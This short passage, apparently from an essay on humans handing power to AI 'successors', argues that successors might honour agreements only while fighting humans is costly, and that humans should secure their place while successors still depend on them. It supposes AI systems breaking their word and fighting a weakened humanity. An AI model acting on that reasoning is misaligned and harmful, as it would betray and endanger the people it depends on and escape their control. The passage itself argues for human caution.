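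The successors could have practical reasons to keep their word, since secure boundaries save resources that both sides would otherwise spend on fighting. But the weaker humans became, the fewer resources the successors would need to fight them. Humans who want a guaranteed place in the future would therefore do better to secure it before they hand anything over, while the successors' existence still depends on humans.
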